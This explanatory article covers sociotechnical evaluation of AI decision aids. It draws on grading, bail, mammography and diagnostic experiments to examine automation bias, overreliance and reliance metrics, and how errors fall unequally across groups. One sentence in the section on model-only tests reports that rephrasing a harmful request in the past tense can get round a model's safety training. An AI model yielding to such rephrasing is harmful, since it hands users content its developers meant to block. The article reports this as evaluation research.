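# Sociotechnical evaluation of AI: how professionals use AI suggestions, and what follows for the people they decide about

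## What is evaluated when professionals use AI suggestions

Sociotechnical evaluation assesses an AI system together with the people and organisation that use it and the rules they work under. Evaluators examine the system's outputs, the decisions people make with them, and what then happens to the people those decisions are about. The approach matters most where a professional makes the final decision, such as when a doctor reads a scan with a suggested diagnosis beside it, a judge decides on bail with a risk score in the file, or a benefits officer opens a claim that software has flagged. A model-only test, by contrast, examines the model's outputs with no real user or workplace involved.

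Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos ran a school grading experiment with 1,339 serving teachers in Greece, published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026. In one version, described by the news site Silicon Canals, teachers saw a pupil's exercise with four of its five parts ticked as correct. The ticked parts added up to 8 points, but the suggested grade was 5. The researchers told half the teachers that the grade came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI. Teachers were more likely to accept the unfair grade when they believed it came from AI, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*.

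The output here is the number 5. A model-only test compares it with the correct grade and records an error of three points, which is accurate and useful. The test does not cover the decision, when a teacher enters a grade. Both groups had the same exercise and the same wrong number, so the model would have scored the same in both, yet the grades they entered differed. The consequence follows the decision, but the experiment could not show it because it used a vignette (a written or simulated case that participants decide). In a real school, the 5 would go into a pupil's record, and whether the pupil lost a place on a course because of it would depend on the school's rules and on whether anyone heard an appeal.

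*The harsh verdict gets a pass* (2026) describes a second version of the exercise, in which the work deserved 2 out of 10 and the suggestion was again 5. A benchmark that averages the size of errors treats the two versions alike, since the suggestion is three points off in both. But the suggestion is too harsh on the pupil in the first version and too generous in the second. It was in the harsh version that the AI label drew teachers' grades closer to the wrong number.

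Megalokonomou, quoted in Monash University's *AI blind spot*, says the team wanted to test the standard reassurance, "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work". The result counts against that reassurance, but the experiment compared only two labels. It shows how much more a wrong grade influences teachers when they attribute it to an AI, and did not test how the same teachers would have marked without a suggestion.

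### What tests of the model alone cover

Testers measure an AI model's accuracy on fixed sets of questions, and check whether it drops in other languages or for particular groups. They probe for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at persuasion or cyberattack. They also attack the model, by hand or with other software, to see whether it will produce what its developers meant to block. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI by more than 100 experts, mentions that putting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get round a model's safety training. Testers look for other technical weaknesses too, such as private data leaking from the training material. A hospital needs to know how often its diagnostic software is wrong before it asks subtler questions about it.

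High benchmark scores do not reliably carry over to clinical practice. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 39 medical benchmarks, reports that language models now routinely beat humans on medical licensing examinations, but that how this translates to clinical practice remains poorly characterised. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models given extra training to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of their more reliable counterparts. In another study they cite, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Even these findings concern only the models' outputs and do not show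 whether a doctor acted on an unsafe answer.

Whether adding people to a test helps depends on what they do there. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), participants in most safety evaluations that include people rate the model's outputs for harm or truthfulness. These evaluations do not observe how the outputs affect the participants' own judgement. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adds that most tests look at single replies and assume one universal user, although a novice and an expert may treat the same reply quite differently. One of its examples is a user who trusts a model's biased judgement and makes a discriminatory hiring decision. This harms the applicant, who never used the system. The patients, pupils, defendants and claimants about whom professionals decide are usually in the same position.

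### Coal mines and reactors

Chen and Metcalf's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* traces the word "sociotechnical" to a study of a coal mine. After the Second World War, a group of British sociologists who had worked for the military founded the Tavistock Institute, and the owner of a large mine became one of their first clients. He had bought machinery that could cut enormous faces of coal and should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns cancelled the gain. The researchers watched and interviewed the miners. Under the old method, small, stable teams had each worked their own tunnel and earned by weight, which gave them quick feedback, pride in the work and rivals to beat. The new machines needed many men at once and merged their output into one anonymous total. The Tavistock group concluded that the mine would recover its efficiency only if the owner treated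 machinery and social order as one unit, a "socio-technical system".

Chen and Metcalf argue that the term "sociotechnical" has become vague in AI policy, where some documents leave it undefined and others apply it to anything complicated. They use it to mean an empirical method for observing technology in the setting where it is used, which complements technical analysis but does not replace it.

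Safety engineers also came to evaluate whole systems, including the people in them. They used to analyse how each component of a plant could fail and treat the sum of those findings as the safety of the whole. This suited hazardous materials in confined processes, but it suits software badly because people and programs interact far more freely than valves do, and those interactions can cause accidents. System safety, the discipline that replaced the older practice, therefore examines the whole arrangement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) traces its use in aircraft flight control and nuclear reactor control, where assessors check that a critical system keeps working as intended even when a person makes a mistake. *Toward Sociotechnical AI* (Dobbe and Wolters, 2024) applies the approach to machine learning and looks for vulnerabilities that emerge in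 the context of use. On this view, designers and schools should expect that a teacher may approve a wrong grade without checking it, and plan for that.

### Automation bias and the ways of relying on advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. Bengio and colleagues point to earlier research in aviation and task monitoring, where automated aids that didn't use AI led people to make two kinds of mistakes. People overlooked problems that the system had failed to flag, and they acted on wrong advice. For example, a crew might stop checking its instruments because no warning has sounded, or shut down a healthy engine because of a false alarm. Both mistakes carry over to professional work. A radiologist can miss a tumour because the software left that part of the scan unmarked, even if the software made no wrong suggestion.

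The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Its main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and when they held more favourable attitudes to AI. Annotation is very different from sentencing or child protection, so the experiment does not show how large the effect would be there. The finding about effort probably does apply, at least as a warning to anyone who designs a form that lets people accept a suggestion with one click but requires a written justification to change it. According to the report, the strength and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

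Overreliance means following a wrong AI suggestion when the person would otherwise have decided correctly. The term is commonly used more broadly. *Unmitigated* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes corporate guidance that defines overreliance as users accepting incorrect or incomplete output, with a doctor as the example. This broader definition makes overreliance easier to count, but it attributes to the AI mistakes the doctor would have made anyway.

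If a student's work deserves an 8 and the AI suggests 5, a teacher who would have written 8 unaided but now writes 5 has overrelied on the suggestion. A teacher who would have written 5 anyway has also made an error, but the suggestion did not cause it. Underreliance is rejecting a correct suggestion and deciding wrongly, as when the AI suggests 8 and the teacher writes 5. Any departure from the suggestion is an override, whether it corrects an error or introduces one, so a high override rate is weak evidence about quality until someone checks whether the teacher or the AI was right.

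Selective adherence means following AI advice more readily when it fits what one already believes about a person or group. A teacher might accept an unfairly low AI-suggested grade of 5 for a pupil she thinks weak, but correct the same grade to 8 for a pupil she thinks bright. If we looked only at how often she corrected the AI across the class, she would seem moderately careful. Only a comparison between pupils of equal merit would show the unfairness, which could arise even if the AI treated them all identically.

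Automation bias is one of several causes of overreliance. A tired doctor with forty patients waiting may accept a suggestion she half doubts, and so may an official whose manager counts how often staff override the AI. To separate such effects from ordinary error, evaluators compare decisions made by the human alone, by the AI alone and by the human with AI. Numerical measures of reliance build on that comparison. But the human-alone baseline can change. Bengio and colleagues report a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced.

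### Three layers, and how much work each has received

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, combine these strands into a framework that later work often uses, with three layers that take in progressively more context. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including the training data, and includes model-only tests. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, and evaluators study whether it does its job, for whom it works well, and whether it has side effects such as overreliance. The systemic impact layer covers effects on the institutions, economy and natural environment around the system, including local ones such as a tool's effect on care in one clinic.

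For the grading tool, evaluators at the first layer would measure how often the suggested grades are wrong. At the second, they would find out whether teachers correct the wrong grades, and for which pupils. At the third, they would ask whether adopting the tool changes which children a school places in which classes. Evaluators need not take the layers in order and can work on all three at once. The boundaries between layers are gradual, and an uneven pattern among users at the second may be an early sign of an unequal outcome at the third. Weidinger and colleagues wrote for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound, but they expect the framework to fit other kinds, and it seems to fit a court's risk score well.

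They also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI known to their group by 10 October 2023. Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, report that 85.6% of these evaluations concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, then searched systematically for evaluations up to December 2023, reviewed more than 200, and found the same shortage of work on people and institutions.

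Those percentages are out of date, and the 2023 survey included only evaluations that researchers had already applied to generative systems. It therefore left out studies of judges using risk scores and of radiologists using older diagnostic software.

No later survey seems to have repeated the count by layer. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued at release and 248 later sources, but it covered only properties of the model. It excluded effects on people and society because evaluating a system in use takes knowledge of the setting that model developers often lack. That is a fair reason, but it leaves the evaluation to the hospital, the school or the regulator.

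The closest recent figures come from medicine. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *Nature Medicine*, identified 4,609 peer-reviewed clinical studies of large language models published between January 2022 and September 2025. Exam-style tasks were used in 1,704 studies and simulated scenarios in 1,857. The remaining 1,048 used real patient data, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials, about 0.4% of all the studies. These categories do not match the three layers, because a study can run a model on real patient records without any doctor taking part. The count of 1,048 therefore, if anything, overstates how much is known about use.

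Newer benchmarks have begun to evaluate AI's effects on people without observing real users. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, scored ten leading models on whether their behaviour supports or undermines users' wellbeing, across 48,540 conversations. One language model played the user in each conversation and another acted as judge, with human experts reviewing a sample. This method can show how a model behaves towards a user who relies on it, but finding out whether real people rely on it, and what happens to their decisions, requires other methods.

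### The kinds of evidence

Theoretical work can show when an accurate adviser makes decisions worse. Controlled experiments, often with vignettes and planted errors (wrong suggestions that researchers insert), show who catches mistakes, though the cases are usually invented. Researchers need randomised field trials to learn whether a tool changes what working judges, doctors or teachers decide and what happens to people afterwards. Where randomisation isn't possible, they may be able to use a phased rollout, comparing places that get the system early with places that get it later. Pilots, which are limited and temporary uses in real work, and studies of staff at their desks show how people fit a tool into their day, including workarounds its designers did not foresee. Investigations reconstruct how a system already in use harmed people, but are less suited to estimating how common the harm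 is. An impact assessment is a documented forecast of whom a system may affect and how, usually made before the system goes into use. An impact study, like an official field test, measures what the system changed.

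## Why an accurate model can still lead to worse decisions

A court considering a risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or offend again, will usually want to know first how accurate the score is. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, separates three questions: whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than an unaided judge, and whether decisions improve when a judge, who still has the last word, sees its recommendation. A hospital with diagnostic software or a benefits office with a fraud flag can ask the same questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

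An accurate risk score can lead to worse decisions partly because judges and scores use different information. A score uses recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. A judge sees those too, as well as unrecorded facts such as remorse or a gang tattoo. But judges can also be swayed by things that have little or no bearing on risk, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. Ideally, the judge would use the score to reduce this noise and use the unrecorded facts to correct the score. Whether that happens depends on which recommendations the judge accepts, and nobody can work that out from the accuracy of the score or the judge.

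### From predicting well to deciding better

Researchers often measure how well a risk score predicts reoffending with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffends above a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Plain accuracy can mislead when reoffending is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time. They cite a 2021 review by Desmarais and colleagues, which found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, clearly better than chance but well short of perfect.

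The evidence is mixed on whether such tools beat judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment, one of the best-known American scores, misclassified more defendants than judges deciding alone, and that following it would have meant imposing cash bail unnecessarily often. Kleinberg and colleagues got the opposite result in 2018 with their own machine-learning model. The judges in their data released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as defendants with a 48% risk. In a simulation, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

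That simulation replaces the judge, which no court proposes to do. When people receive the advice but still make the decision, the gains are smaller. In a laboratory study by Green and Chen, participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. In another, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. The participants in these studies weren't judges, but the results show that an accurate recommendation can lose much of its value when a person makes the final decision.

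### Microsoft's MAI-DxO study

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. The study provides strong evidence that an AI can beat doctors at a hard task, but it provides no evidence about what happens when doctors use the AI.

The test turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the project, describes the procedure. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If someone orders a test that the published case never mentioned, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result,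 because replying "not available" would hint that the line of inquiry was wrong. Another language model grades the diagnosis on a five-point scale. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient would then get largely the same treatment.

MAI-DxO is a single language model that plays all five doctors on a panel. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one vetoes expensive tests of little value and one checks the others' work. The system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the journal cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

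Minor objections to the grading can't account for a gap this large, but its size does depend on the comparison group Microsoft chose. Access to reference works alone made a difference of 14 percentage points, and the physicians worked individually, whereas a hospital might send a case this hard to a team of specialists. We can also infer little from the 83% about performance on an ordinary ward, because these cases are unusually difficult.

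A doctor who sees MAI-DxO's diagnosis might accept it when it is right, or reject it because it names a disease she has never seen. EconoTimes notes that the system's scores do not show whether it would improve decisions or patients' health. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. Moving from simulated cases to real patients would be a considerable step. But if the physicians' evaluations are independent, the study will again compare doctors with the AI, and will not test doctors who use it.

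### How to measure reliance

To find out how professionals use AI advice, evaluators need to know what the professional would have decided alone, what the AI suggested and what the professional finally decided. They also need a correct answer to compare all three with. Courts often lack one because nobody observes what a detained person would have done if released (the selective labels problem).

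AI advice can make a decision more or less accurate only when the professional would have given a different answer and one of the two answers is right. Among cases where the AI is right and the professional would have been wrong, the share in which the professional switches to the AI's answer is the rate of switching to right advice. The remaining share is underreliance. Among cases where the AI is wrong and the professional would have been right, the share in which the professional switches to the AI's answer is the rate of switching to wrong advice, which measures overreliance.

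Evaluators report these two rates alongside the accuracy of the human alone, the AI alone and the human with AI. Many also report an agreement rate, the share of all final decisions that match the AI's suggestion. The example below shows why they should calculate all these figures separately for each group of people the decisions affect.

Researchers cannot directly observe what a professional who saw the AI's advice would have decided without it. They can ask for a decision first, then show the suggestion and record any change. This shows which individual decisions changed, but people who have just committed to an answer may defend it more stubbornly than they would at work, where the suggestion is often on the screen from the start. Researchers can instead decide at random who sees the advice and compare the two groups' accuracy, separately for cases where the AI was right and where it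 was wrong. This is closer to real work, but it shows only the net effect on a group and does not show who switched.

Some studies use simpler measures. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the annotation experiment that the *International AI Safety Report* relies on, 2,784 people checked suggested values for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers counted undercorrection, when a participant left a wrong value in place, and overcorrection, when a participant changed a right one. These counts are easy to collect and useful for comparing form designs. But all eight versions of the task included suggestions, so the counts can't separate mistakes caused by the suggestions from mistakes people would have made anyway. Undercorrection therefore matches only the broader definition of overreliance, which includes both.

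### A worked example

Suppose a professional deciding alone is right in 80% of cases and the AI is right in 90%. Their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the professional is. The professional switches to the AI's answer in half the cases where only the AI is right, and in 60% of the cases where only the professional is right. When both are right or both are wrong, the advice doesn't change whether the decision is correct.

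The middle column of the table shows 1,000 such cases. The right-hand column shows the same professional, with the same habits, deciding about a group of people for whom the AI is right only 70% of the time.

| Out of 1,000 cases | AI right in 90% | AI right in 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Both would be right | 720 | 560 |
| Only the AI is right | 180 | 140 |
| Only the professional would be right | 80 | 240 |
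| Both would be wrong | 20 | 60 |
| Mistakes the professional corrects by switching | 90 | 70 |
| Mistakes the professional makes by switching | 48 | 144 |
| Right decisions with AI | 842 | 726 |

With the better AI, accuracy rises from 80% to 84.2%, though the AI alone would have scored 90%. For the group the AI handles badly, accuracy falls from 80% to 72.6%, so these people would be better off if the professional had no AI.

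In symbols, let h be the professional's accuracy alone and a the AI's, and let r and w be the rates of switching to right and to wrong advice. Then

accuracy with AI = h + (1 − h) × a × r − h × (1 − a) × w.

The middle term counts the mistakes that the advice corrects, and the last term counts the mistakes that it causes.

This professional gets 90% of cases right when the AI is right, up from 80%, but only 32% when the AI is wrong. Both rates are the same for everyone because the professional's habits are the same. The group in the right-hand column is harmed because it has three times as many cases where the AI is wrong.

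If this group makes up a fifth of all cases, overall accuracy is about 81.9%, almost two percentage points higher than when the professional worked alone. An evaluation that reported only this average would show a modest improvement, although decisions about this group are now wrong 27% of the time instead of 20%.

The formula also shows that an AI can be more accurate than the professional and still make her decisions worse. With these habits, the AI must be right in about 82.8% of cases before it helps. An AI that is right in 82% is two points more accurate than the professional, yet it lowers her accuracy from 80% to 79.6%. A less accurate AI can improve decisions if the 80%-accurate professional using it switches to right advice in 80% of cases and to wrong advice in only 20%. Her accuracy then rises to 86.4%, even with the AI that is right only 70% of the time.

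The example assumes that the AI and the professional make errors independently, which is a simplification, since some scans are hard for everybody. If 80 of the AI's 100 errors fell on cases the professional would also get wrong, the result in the middle column would be 84.8% rather than 84.2%, so this assumption matters little here. The invented switching rates matter much more. Courts may look quite different from the example, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find frequent overriding there and little sign of overreliance.

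### Why agreement does not show overreliance

The agreement rate probably appeals to organisations because they can calculate it from their own logs without knowing who was right. Suppose the decisions in the example are all yes or no, so two wrong answers always match. In the middle column the professional then agrees with the AI in 87.8% of cases. A professional who never looked at the advice would still agree with the AI in 74% of cases, because both are usually right. A manager who saw only the 87.8% might well mistake it for evidence of rubber-stamping.

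The remaining 13.8 points come from switching, and the agreement rate is 87.8% whether those switches are good or bad. If the professional switched only to right advice, accuracy would be 93.8%. If the professional accepted every piece of wrong advice and made the remaining switches to right advice, accuracy would be 77.8%, lower than when working alone.

Comparing agreement between groups can mislead. The professional agrees with the AI 83.4% of the time about the group it handles badly, which is less often than for everyone else, but accepts over three times as many of the AI's mistakes about that group. Someone who took low agreement as a sign of careful review would wrongly conclude that these people were getting extra scrutiny.

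### When accuracy or reliance differs between groups

An AI may be less reliable for some groups for ordinary reasons, such as having fewer examples of them to learn from. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) discusses loan applicants whose credit histories are patchy because lenders turned away people like them in the past. Two models with similar overall accuracy can differ in how uncertain they are about each group, so a buyer who compares only overall accuracy will miss the difference.

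One remedy is to hide the AI's suggestion when the model is unsure. In the worked example, if the system hid its suggestions for exactly the group it handles badly, that group would return to 80% and the overall figure would rise to 83.4%. Sargeant and colleagues object that people from the less well-documented group would then wait longer for a manual review and depend more on which loan officer they get. They argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, even though the rule never mentions any group. They also question the assumption that an unaided human does better on the uncertain cases, since a loan officer cannot know the future either.

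They prefer to show every prediction and mark the uncertain ones with a yellow flag, but say it is unclear whether this would improve decisions. The flag would help if it made professionals less willing to follow wrong advice without reducing their willingness to follow right advice by as much. Explanations often don't have this selective effect. Sargeant and colleagues cite several studies in which people accepted a model's output more readily when it came with an explanation, whether or not the output was correct. If an explanation raised both switching rates in the example by 20 percentage points, accuracy would rise from 84.2% to 86.2% where the AI is right 90% of the time, but fall from 72.6% to 70.6% for the group where it is right 70% of the time.

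Selective adherence can produce unequal treatment even when the AI is equally accurate for every group. Suppose a benefits official decides 1,000 claims from long-standing residents and 1,000 from newcomers. Half the claims in each group deserve approval. In both groups, the official alone is right in 80% of cases and the AI in 90%, whether or not the claim deserves approval. But the official distrusts newcomers. When the AI contradicts the official's view of a newcomer's claim, the official accepts 90% of its suggestions to refuse and only 20% of its suggestions to approve. For residents, these two rates are reversed.

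The AI makes as many mistakes about newcomers as about residents. Without it, the official would wrongly refuse 100 of the 500 deserving applicants in each group. With it, the official wrongly refuses 118 of the deserving newcomers and 27 of the deserving residents.

Most of the measures defined above would not reveal this. Accuracy with AI is 85.5% and both switching rates are 55% for both groups, and agreement is also identical. The newcomers' extra wrongful refusals don't show up in these totals because the official also wrongly approves fewer of their undeserving claims. To find the problem, an evaluator has to split the switching rates by the AI's recommendation as well as by group, and count wrongful refusals separately from wrongful approvals. Experiments would have to establish how often real officials behave this way.

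### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

In the worked example, the human with AI is 84.2% accurate, which is between the human's 80% and the AI's 90%. Experiments have tended to find something similar. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

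*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same research group, suggests that the finding isn't limited to the older kinds of AI used in most of those experiments. It expresses results as standardised differences, in which 1 means a gap as large as the typical spread between scores. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, compared with 0.64 in the 2024 analysis. But they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, compared with 0.23 before. The shortfall hasn't clearly grown, because the new estimate's margin of error, 0.18 to 0.52, includes the old figure.

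Only 171 of the results in the update included the AI working alone. The great majority of experiments therefore test whether AI helps people, without showing whether a person with AI does better than the AI alone. The results also vary between studies far more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular clinic or court. Falling short of the AI alone matters most where an organisation could let the AI decide. Where the law requires a human decision, the practical choice is between a professional with the tool and one without it, and people in these experiments did better with AI on average.

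The formula helps to explain the shortfall. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often is in effect choosing at random between their own answer and the AI's, so their accuracy falls between the two. To beat both, the professional has to accept right advice more often than wrong advice. The professional in the worked example does the opposite, accepting 50% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, so the combination can't beat both, however accurate the AI is. With an AI that was also right 80% of the time, the combination would score 78.4%, lower than either alone.

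People need some knowledge that the AI lacks to tell when its advice is wrong. Angelova and colleagues, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, found that a minority of judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Both these judges and those who did worse used information beyond the algorithm's score. The judges who did better were less likely to release defendants whose case files showed aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. Those who did worse tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. The sample was only 62 judges, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

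### What changes as the AI becomes more accurate

Suppose the AI in the worked example improves from 90% to 99% accuracy while the professional's habits stay the same. The professional's accuracy with AI rises from 84.2% to 89.4%. Overreliance now causes about 5 mistakes in every 1,000 cases, down from 48. But in the same 1,000 cases, the professional rejects 99 correct suggestions that would have corrected a mistake, so underreliance accounts for nearly all the avoidable harm. The professional with AI is now 9.6 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, up from 5.8.

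As the AI becomes more accurate, it also becomes much harder for a professional to improve on its performance. A careful professional might follow wrong advice in only 10% of the cases where it would mislead her. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she outperforms it by accepting more than 60% of the advice that would correct her. If the AI is right 99% of the time, she must accept more than 96% of that advice, while still rejecting 90% of the wrong suggestions that would mislead her.

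MAI-DxO's scores on the journal cases can serve as an illustration, though nobody has measured how often doctors who use it accept its right and wrong suggestions. Suppose a doctor is right in 36% of cases on her own and sees suggestions that are right in 83%, with errors independent of hers. Suppose also that she accepts 60% of the wrong suggestions in cases she would have got right. If she accepts 20% of the right suggestions in cases she would have got wrong, her accuracy rises to 43%. If she accepts 90% of them, it rises to 80%. For cases this hard, the benefit to patients would depend mostly on whether doctors believe correct diagnoses they did not think of themselves.

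Overreliance can still be a problem when the AI is right 99% of the time on average, because it may do much worse on one group or in one hospital. In the worked example, the advice does harm wherever the AI's accuracy drops below about 82.8%, however good it is elsewhere. Overreliance also becomes harder to study as the AI's mistakes become rarer. An AI that is right 99% of the time gets only 8 cases in 1,000 wrong that the professional would have got right, so even a large study of ordinary work would contain very few chances to see whether anyone catches its mistakes.

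## Experiments that plant errors in AI suggestions

An accurate AI makes few mistakes for researchers to observe in ordinary work, so many researchers plant errors in its suggestions. They can then show the same wrong suggestion to dozens of doctors or teachers and count how many correct it. These experiments can measure how readily professionals switch to wrong advice, but not how often an AI gives it, because the researchers set the error rate.

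### How the experiments work

Researchers start with cases whose right answer they know, such as scans that specialists have classified or school exercises with a marking scheme. They attach an AI suggestion to each case and make some suggestions wrong. The wrong suggestions have to be plausible, or participants will realize that errors were planted. The researchers then decide at random who sees which suggestions. Finally, they score everyone's answers, ideally with assessors who don't know what each participant saw.

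Planting errors also lets researchers separate the effect of a misleading suggestion from the effect of a difficult case. A real model's mistakes tend to fall on hard cases, so a doctor who makes the same mistake may have been misled by the model or may have found the case hard.

The comparison group determines what these experiments measure. Comparing wrong advice with no advice measures only the harm of being misled. Comparing it with right advice also includes the loss of good advice, and two of the main experiments on doctors made only this comparison. To find out whether it matters that the advice is automated, researchers have to compare it with identical advice from a person.

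### Radiologists reading mammograms

In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a newly developed AI product had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

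*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, gives the results by experience. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* gives the figures of around 80% as the radiologists' accuracy when the advice was correct, though people sometimes read them as normal performance. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right on their own, for instance, then correct advice helped them by 20 points and wrong advice hurt them by 40. The experiment leaves little doubt that wrong suggestions swayed even experts, but it can't show how much of the 60-point fall came from each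 effect.

A missing suggestion can mislead too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This study did include unaided reading, so the 32-point drop is a direct estimate of harm, although it comes from only ten readers and a case set with unusually many AI errors.

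### Physicians consulting ChatGPT

Chatbots present their advice as fluent reasoning, which may be harder to check than a category assigned to a scan. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested how such advice affected 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

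Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

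Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (margin of error 8.3 to 19.7). It was 18.3 points when the researchers counted only whether the physician's top diagnosis was right.

Participants could choose whether to look at the AI's advice, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. The 14-point average also includes cases with sound advice and physicians who never consulted ChatGPT, so the harm to a physician who read a wrong recommendation was presumably greater.

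### Would any false information do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that this trial may show the effect of any false information. Doctors who read something false about a case are likely to reason less well about it, whatever the source. A mistaken letter from a specialist might have caused the same 14-point drop. If so, the trial shows that doctors are vulnerable to bad information, but not that they are especially vulnerable when it comes from a machine.

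The objection makes no difference to a patient whose doctor followed the wrong advice. A hospital that installs an AI adds a new source of false information, whatever makes doctors believe it. But the objection does affect how to prevent these errors. If doctors trust AI in particular too much, teaching them about its weaknesses may help. If they will accept any plausible falsehood, the hospital would do better to make claims easier to check, including those of colleagues.

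Adding two more groups of physicians would settle the matter. One would diagnose the same six cases without advice, which would show whether the planted errors made physicians do worse than they would have alone. The other would get the same wrong recommendations, presented as a colleague's. If this group did as badly as the physicians with ChatGPT, Zwaan and colleagues would be right, but if the ChatGPT group did worse, only the difference between the two groups would count as automation bias.

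*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows how much a comparison group without advice can change a study's conclusions. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened in and suggested possible diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions only in a randomly chosen part of the consultations. The wrong suggestions were the AI's own mistakes, not planted errors.

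When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. The matches with hidden suggestions presumably occurred because the same symptoms misled both the doctor and the AI. Only the remaining 17 percentage points could be the effect of seeing the suggestion, and with so few doctors even that difference was not statistically significant. In breast imaging, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, a rule that would have attributed the full 55.8% to the AI's influence.

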